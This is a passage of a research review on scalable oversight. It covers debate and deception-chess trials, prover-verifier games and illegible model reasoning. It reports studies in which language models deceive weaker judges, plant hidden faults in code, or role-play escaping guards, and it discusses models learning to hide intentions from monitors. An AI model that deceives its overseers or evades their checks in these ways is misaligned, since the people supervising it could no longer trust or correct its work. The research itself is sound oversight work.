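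The whole design takes only 1,800 bits to write down, about as much as 225 letters of ordinary text. It was still hard to explain, because the circuit relied on physical details of one particular chip. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, it performed worse. He and Paul Layzell later worked out much of how it operated, but not all.

In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and their collaborators published a method for designing the tiny metal structures that guide radio signals on a chip. Engineers usually choose from familiar shapes with known effects. The new method divides the surface into small squares, and a program chooses which ones to cover with metal. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. A neural network quickly predicts how a pattern would behave, and a search program uses those predictions to improve the design.

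The resulting patterns look almost random, but some outperform conventional designs. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement. Physicists know the equations that govern the signals, but each square affects many others, so it is hard to assign a purpose to any one of them. Nobody seems to have found a short explanation for these patterns, though engineers have little reason to look for one when they can measure whether a chip works. Sengupta's group also warned that the method sometimes produces faulty designs, which engineers have to correct.

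### Experiments that looked impossible

Some strange designs made sense once physicists recognised an idea in them. An interferometer splits a beam of light, sends the parts along different paths and recombines them to reveal tiny changes in the paths' lengths. LIGO, an observatory in the United States, uses interferometers to detect gravitational waves. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which presents 50 computer-designed detectors that, in simulations, outperform the best designs people had proposed for the next generation.

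The program's first designs looked like a mess, without the symmetry that physicists expect. In one, the program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The researchers took months to understand why this helped. They concluded that the ring probably reduces quantum noise through a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had put into practice. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had known about the idea in time.

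This is close to what p.b. would predict, since a design that looked ugly turned out to rest on a neat idea. But Russian researchers had already found that idea. Without their work, Adhikari's group would have had to invent the principle to explain the ring, and might still be puzzled by it. The group also removed much of the clutter before they understood the design, so the program's raw output was less elegant than the version they explained. Researchers have yet to fully explain many of the other published designs.

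An earlier case comes from experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked even when they are far apart. Dharna and colleagues mention computer-designed experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. They cite a 2017 paper by Krenn and others on a method that grew out of such a design. Krenn's program had proposed creating a kind of entanglement with equipment that he believed couldn't produce it, so he suspected a bug.

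The explanation is fairly short. Certain crystals occasionally emit a pair of photons. The experimenter lines up two crystals so that a pair from the first follows exactly the same paths as a pair from the second, and alters the first crystal's photons before they reach the second. When a pair arrives, nothing records which crystal it came from, so in quantum theory both possibilities contribute to the result, and the photons are entangled. Here too, the principle was known but its use was unfamiliar, since physicists had lined up crystals like this in the early 1990s but not for this purpose.

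### Speedruns and the gap between tools and hands

People who want to finish a video game quickly have good reason to learn any strategy that works, however silly it looks. To make a tool-assisted speedrun, they advance the game one frame at a time, go back after every mistake, and sometimes let a program try many combinations of button presses. A computer then plays the finished sequence at normal speed. People and machines produce these runs together, so the strategies aren't purely machine-made, but they include actions that nobody could discover or perform in ordinary play.

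One of the best-known tricks is in the fourth world of *Super Mario Bros.* (1985). A hidden vine leads to a room from which the player can skip to the last world, but climbing it takes several seconds. To avoid the climb, the runner makes Mario jump backwards into some blocks, which looks like a beginner's mistake, and then sends him down a nearby pipe. The pipe normally leads to an underground room, but after this jump it takes Mario to the room above the vine.

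The exploit can be explained in a few sentences. The game stores only one destination at a time, and it switches from the vine's destination to the pipe's when the screen has scrolled far enough. Bumping into a block from behind pushes Mario forward without scrolling the screen, so he reaches the pipe while the game still stores the vine's destination.

Human runners have learned this trick and most of the others in the tool-assisted run, including some they once considered too precise for human hands. In September 2023 the runner Niftski finished the game in 4 minutes 54.631 seconds. By the same timing rules, the tool-assisted run took 4 minutes 54.265 seconds, which is faster by about 22 frames, or 0.12 per cent of the run. The gap can be much larger in longer games. The best human runs that collect all 120 stars in *Super Mario 64* take about 95 minutes, compared with about 80 for a tool-assisted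 run from 2012.

In both games, runners understand why the tricks work, and the remaining gap is mostly because they can't press every button in exactly the right sixtieth of a second. This is good evidence that people can learn strategies that seem absurd at first, at least when they can inspect the game's code and practise on an exact copy thousands of times. As a participant in the earlier forum exchange pointed out, nobody has such a copy of the real world. A runner can also test a trick at no risk, whereas someone judging a strategy for an economy or an epidemic may have only one attempt.

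### Which cases people hear about

All these examples became known partly because somebody found them surprising. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that their 26 anecdotes are curated. The scientists involved supplied 16 of them as new first-hand accounts, and the rest came from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. A program that produced a tidy circuit any engineer would recognise wouldn't have made the list. The collection therefore shows what can happen but not how often it does.

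Failures also tend to go unreported. When OpenAI published its ten August results, Willison (2026) noted the lack of information about how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The October release was better in this respect. If 63 per cent of the 372 groups are fully solved, that is about 234, or 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems. But a model could solve these in about three hours of computing on average, so their proofs may well be shorter and closer to known ideas than proofs of the problems it couldn't solve.

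Another bias arises after a result appears, because people are more likely to keep studying a design, and to write about it, if it begins to make sense. Suppose a program produces 50 strange designs and physicists study ten of them closely. They explain six, publish those explanations and give up on the other four without reporting it. Readers of the published explanations will get the impression that strange designs usually contain a neat idea, but the true share could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the other 44 has one, to nearly 100.

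The bias can also favor examples that are hard to understand. Thompson's circuit is famous because it was so hard to explain, and journalists reported on the unreadable proofs of 2026 within days or weeks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) cites OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, who said the release was only the start of a process and people needed time to understand the work. A paper that baffled an expert in October might be taught in a graduate course in five years.

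The October release would allow a fairer count of how many machine-made proofs people can understand. Researchers could draw 40 of its 372 groups of results at random, give each to two experts for a fixed number of weeks, and let them ask the model for rewrites. The experts would then have to explain the main idea to a colleague who hadn't read the paper, and use it to solve a related problem. Recording the failures as carefully as the successes would give the first real estimate of that number.

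## Experiments in which a weaker judge evaluates a stronger adviser

Nobody can say how often mathematicians are right when they approve new proofs that only a machine could have found. Experimenters can measure judges' accuracy on easier questions, choosing ones whose answers they know and the judges don't. They then need a baseline for comparison, such as the score of someone who guesses or gets no advice.

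### Film reviews judged one step at a time

Ought (2020), which helped develop factored cognition, tested the idea on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

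| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the arguments helped a little. But the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought chose the rules for combining their estimates separately for each row, after seeing the results. For the longest arguments, one rule gave 67 per cent accuracy and another gave 55. The results also don't show whether the smaller claims helped more than quotations alone.

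Under one of the rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review stated it. John Wentworth expected this failure when people divide up a problem.

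Some true claims failed because their evidence was hard to split into separate pieces. One review praised a film indirectly, through a long description of its main character's small humiliations. The paragraph is favourable as a whole, though hardly any of its sentences are favourable on their own. Ought expected larger arguments to capture such cases. In this case, though, anyone could have avoided the problem by reading the review, which takes a few minutes.

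### A chess player with two lying advisers

In chess the judge can see the whole position, so the adviser's advantage comes from skill. *Deception Chess* (2023) describes a game that its author, Zane, organised on LessWrong. A player rated roughly 800 to 900 on the United States scale faced a computer program of intermediate strength, with advice from three players rated 1,500 to 1,600. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make the player lose. In direct play, someone rated 700 points below their opponent would expect to score about 2 per cent.

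The player won, but afterwards put a 70 per cent probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. The liars had mostly given good advice to build trust, and the program played so badly that they never got to exploit that trust. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. One of the liars privately agreed that it was best, so invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and the player chose a quieter move. Computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar had accidentally saved the player from what might have been a losing blunder.

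So the win is poor evidence that the player could tell good advisers from bad ones. The player's account is somewhat more encouraging. The player reported that the advisers suggested many moves he or she would never have considered but could recognise as good, and that judging a move seemed much easier than finding one.

That advantage shrank in a second game, where the player was new to chess and the advisers had ratings of about 1,900 on the website Chess.com. The player lost after using a knight to take a rook, which let White capture the player's queen for nothing. The honest adviser had called taking the rook a horrible blunder, but a liar recommended it and time was running out. The advisers' skill wasn't the only problem, because the player had also struggled with chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars. But the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond one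 or two moves with this player, so they had to argue from general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser.

In *AI debate*, another forum member posted two positions, each with written arguments from a truthful adviser and a deceptive one, and asked readers to choose. In the first position, three readers picked one of the recommended moves, and all three, including one rated 2,100, picked the weaker one. The two moves were close in strength, which made the test hard. One reader, rated about 1,450, said they could no longer spot hidden traps once a line ran to three or more moves.

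The same reader questioned both advisers at length about the second position and decided, with 75 per cent confidence, to trust the liar. According to a chess program, White would have been about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and about two pawns behind after the liar's. The reader had looked for flaws in the liar's advice by asking about several other lines, but had accepted the liar's false claim that Black couldn't safely capture a certain pawn, which was the reply that refuted the liar's move.

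Under the rules, the advisers answered the reader's questions but didn't respond to each other. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the honest adviser would have pointed out the capture. It isn't clear that this would have been enough, because the reader looked at the position afterwards with a chess program and still couldn't see why Black was winning, even six moves deep.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

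Experiments on debate often create the gap between adviser and judge by hiding information from the judge. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a short story that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

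In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters on questions of the same kind. The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Debaters that were better at persuading judges also led them to more accurate verdicts.

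These are large gains, but a judge who had read the story could have answered many of the questions unaided. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, where they distinguish privileged information from a gap in capability. Quotations mostly help a judge who lacks information.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weak language models judging stronger ones. They hid a text from the judge in some tasks and hid nothing in others, including mathematics, coding and logic. On all the tasks, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned side. A more demanding test is whether judges do better with debate than alone. They did on the tasks with hidden text, but results on the rest were mixed. The strongest evidence for debate therefore comes from cases where the judge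 lacks information, which is the easier part of the problem.

### How success depends on the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how quickly a judge's chances fall as the adviser pulls ahead. They treated supervision as a contest between a weaker model that guards against something and a stronger one that tries to get away with it. Each model gets two ratings per contest, one for each role. If the judge's rating is J and the adviser's is A, the judge's chance of winning is

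1 / (1 + 10^((A − J)/400))

Under the standard chess rating formula, a judge rated level with the adviser wins half the time, and one rated 200 points lower wins 24 per cent of the time.

They then asked how a model's rating in a particular contest depends on its general ability, g. Their model has three stretches, which join up:

- Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, so its rating stays at a floor.
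- Between g₁ and g₂, its rating rises by α points for every extra point of general ability.
- Above g₂, it has mastered the contest, and extra ability adds nothing.

They checked this on a variant of Nim in which two players count upwards, adding between 1 and 4 each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The winning method is to say 1, 6, 11 and 16. After saying 1, a player can always reach the next of these numbers by making the opponent's addition and their own total 5. Language models wrote programs to play the game. Once a model was capable enough to find this method, further capability made no difference.

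That plateau is relevant to the dispute between p.b. and Putera. If the best strategy for a task is short enough for the judge to learn, the judge can learn to perform as well as any adviser, however capable. If each increase in ability keeps revealing further useful detail, the judge never catches up. Ratings are therefore some evidence about the strategies themselves, but a plateau shows only that the tested models have stopped improving, which could also happen because they are all stuck at the same point.

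The other four contests were closer to real supervision. The last column gives the weaker side's estimated chance of success when the stronger side is 400 points ahead in general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. With a 400-point lead, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

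| Contest | The weaker side's task | As models improve | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly the killer | Detecting improves faster than deceiving | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading a debate | Judging improves, while debaters' results stay flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden fault in a program | Planting faults improves faster than spotting them | 10.0% |
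| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guarding improves, while escaping stays flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge could be right 50 per cent of the time by tossing a coin, while a random player would almost never win the other contests. Engels and colleagues calculated all four success rates rather than measuring them. They fitted straight lines to the ratings, assumed that the ratings would not level off, and used the most favourable number of supervision steps.

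Those steps come from a scheme in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final adviser is 500 points ahead of the judge in general ability and 300 points ahead at the contest, and each extra point of ability adds one point in either role. By the formula, the judge has a 15 per cent chance of success in a single step. With one model halfway between them, each checker is 50 points behind at the contest and has a 43 per cent chance, which gives 18 per cent for both steps together. Adding a third step lowers the total to 16 per cent. Chains can help much more when the contest favours the checker, but they don't help at all when it favours the model being checked.

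Backdoor Code is the contest most like judging a strategy, because the judge inspects a complete set of instructions and decides whether it does what it should. The stronger model writes a program that must pass its ordinary tests but fail on an input the model has chosen. Stronger models succeeded more often because they were more likely to produce a program that met both conditions. Among the programs that did, those by stronger models were no more likely to deceive the judge.

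This fits p.b.'s remark that unremarkable strategies can succeed through better execution. The evidence is limited because the programs were short and many of the faults would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues also had to instruct the models to deceive, and a model that had practised deception during training might hide its faults better.

### The price of a solution that people can check

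In all these trials the adviser was trying to persuade somebody. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer, not for being understood. Its accuracy rose a great deal. Its written solutions got longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number.

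In an experiment for OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each one. Every judge saw a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would have been correct about 50 per cent of the time. The main experiment produced 15,983 judgements. The company reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those it wrote before this training. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where checking matters most.

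The time limit probably exaggerates the effect, because a long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if it is clear. But the problems were very easy. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father's age is 3 × 3 × 5, or 45. A model can therefore write an unreadable solution to a problem that has a one-line explanation. The fact that no one can understand a stronger system's reasoning is, alone, very weak evidence that the problem needed a strategy too large for people.

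The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller one that judges them, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions they know to be right or wrong. They then train the prover in two roles, a helpful one that is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions and a sneaky one that is rewarded for convincing it with wrong ones. They add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training in the next round, so the same trick shouldn't fool it again.

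After the training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before it, and more of the solutions were correct. OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers alone. Researchers call the missing half a legibility tax, meaning the performance lost in making a system's work checkable.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. In a late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution gives 3.25 gallons instead, which leads to four gallons and $100 each. Like the obfuscated arguments in debate, it has one false step among many true ones, though anyone with a calculator can find this error. People detected fewer of the later sneaky solutions than the early ones, but in a pilot study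 with design flaws.

The method also depended on the difference in size between the two models. It worked when the verifier was trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, the prover's solutions degenerated into filler. One repeated a promise to define some useful concepts and then gave the age of Shawna's father as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and people found the solutions hard to follow.

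Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that these cases would have succeeded with better settings. But if the pattern holds, a very weak judge can make an adviser's explanations worse, because the adviser learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose avoiding the tax by training two models. One learns only to find correct solutions. The other, the translator, then learns to rewrite those solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because they feared that direct pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

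A translation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one in a sum that it had done by other means. This matters a great deal to a judge who wants to know why the adviser prefers one plan to another, but not to one who only wants to know whether a solution is right, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on where it came from. Translation also requires that a short explanation in familiar terms exist. School mathematics problems always have one, but a move in the middle of Roycroft's endgame may not.

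### Reasoning text that people can't follow

Many language models now write pages of reasoning before they answer. A judge could use this text to see how the model reached its conclusion, if the text is readable and the model actually relies on it.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described two such models. It trained the first, R1-Zero, mainly by rewarding correct answers, and the model's score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The company reported that this reward slightly lowered performance. That suggests a small legibility tax, but the reward measures only which language the words belong to, and working written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

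Later in 2025 Arun Jose studied 14 models of this kind. He found that training on correct answers often made the working illegible to people and other models, except in Anthropic's Claude models, though the final answers were clear. The working also became less legible as the questions got harder. Putera's view would predict this pattern, but there is also a more mundane explanation: harder questions lead to longer working, which gives a model more opportunity to drift.

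Jose also tested whether the illegible parts contribute anything. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its working, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the rest was useful. But when he sampled several attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be right. The two results are hard to reconcile. Cutting passages also leaves the model with a broken text unlike anything it saw in training, which could lower its accuracy even if those passages contained no reasoning.

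In a 2025 experiment, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search and then the route. Some models learned from correct steps, and others from steps that belonged to a different maze. The second group did about as well as the first, and sometimes better. Extra text can therefore improve a model's answers without containing an argument for them.

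A judge who tries to decode an adviser's unreadable reasoning may be looking for a strategy that isn't there. The text could be a private shorthand for something simple, a leftover habit from training, or a real argument in unfamiliar concepts. These possibilities have very different implications for whether the best strategies are simple or too large for human minds to understand, and measuring readability doesn't show which one is true.

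### How large a strategy has to be before a judge fails

The judges in these trials went wrong even without an overwhelming amount of detail. A single capture defeated a keen amateur who had questioned both advisers, and an argument of four or five steps hid the fact that a piece of evidence about a film review was missing. A strategy can be elegant to a master and still be too hard for a novice to check. So even if p.b. is right about the best strategies, a weak judge could be in much the same position as if Putera were right, until somebody teaches the judge the master's concepts.

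The trials also don't show how judges would cope with the strategies Putera had in mind. To score a judge, experimenters need to know the answer, so they use school problems, published stories, short programs and chess positions that a computer can evaluate. Most of these have explanations that people already know. The AlphaZero study with grandmasters came closer to the limit of human knowledge, but it measured whether the grandmasters found the program's moves after a lesson, and nobody tried to deceive them.

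Chess endgame tables would let researchers vary the size of the strategy and hold everything else fixed. Two advisers of equal strength could argue over whether a position is a win, in front of a judge who sees the whole board and has plenty of time. Researchers could use wins of 5, 10, 20 and 40 moves to measure how the judge's accuracy falls with length. Comparing long wins that follow a known plan with equally long wins that nobody has explained would separate the effect of a missing explanation from the effect of length.

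A judge's limits can also change which strategies an honest adviser offers. Late in the first deception chess game, Zane suggested pushing a pawn to reach a simple endgame that looked winning. The push resembled a sacrifice, everybody distrusted it, and the player chose another move, which also won easily. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to suggest suspicious-looking moves, even correct ones. An adviser who reasons like that will recommend the best strategy that the judge is likely to accept. In a position with only one winning move, an adviser who held it back because it looked wrong could only recommend moves that don't win.
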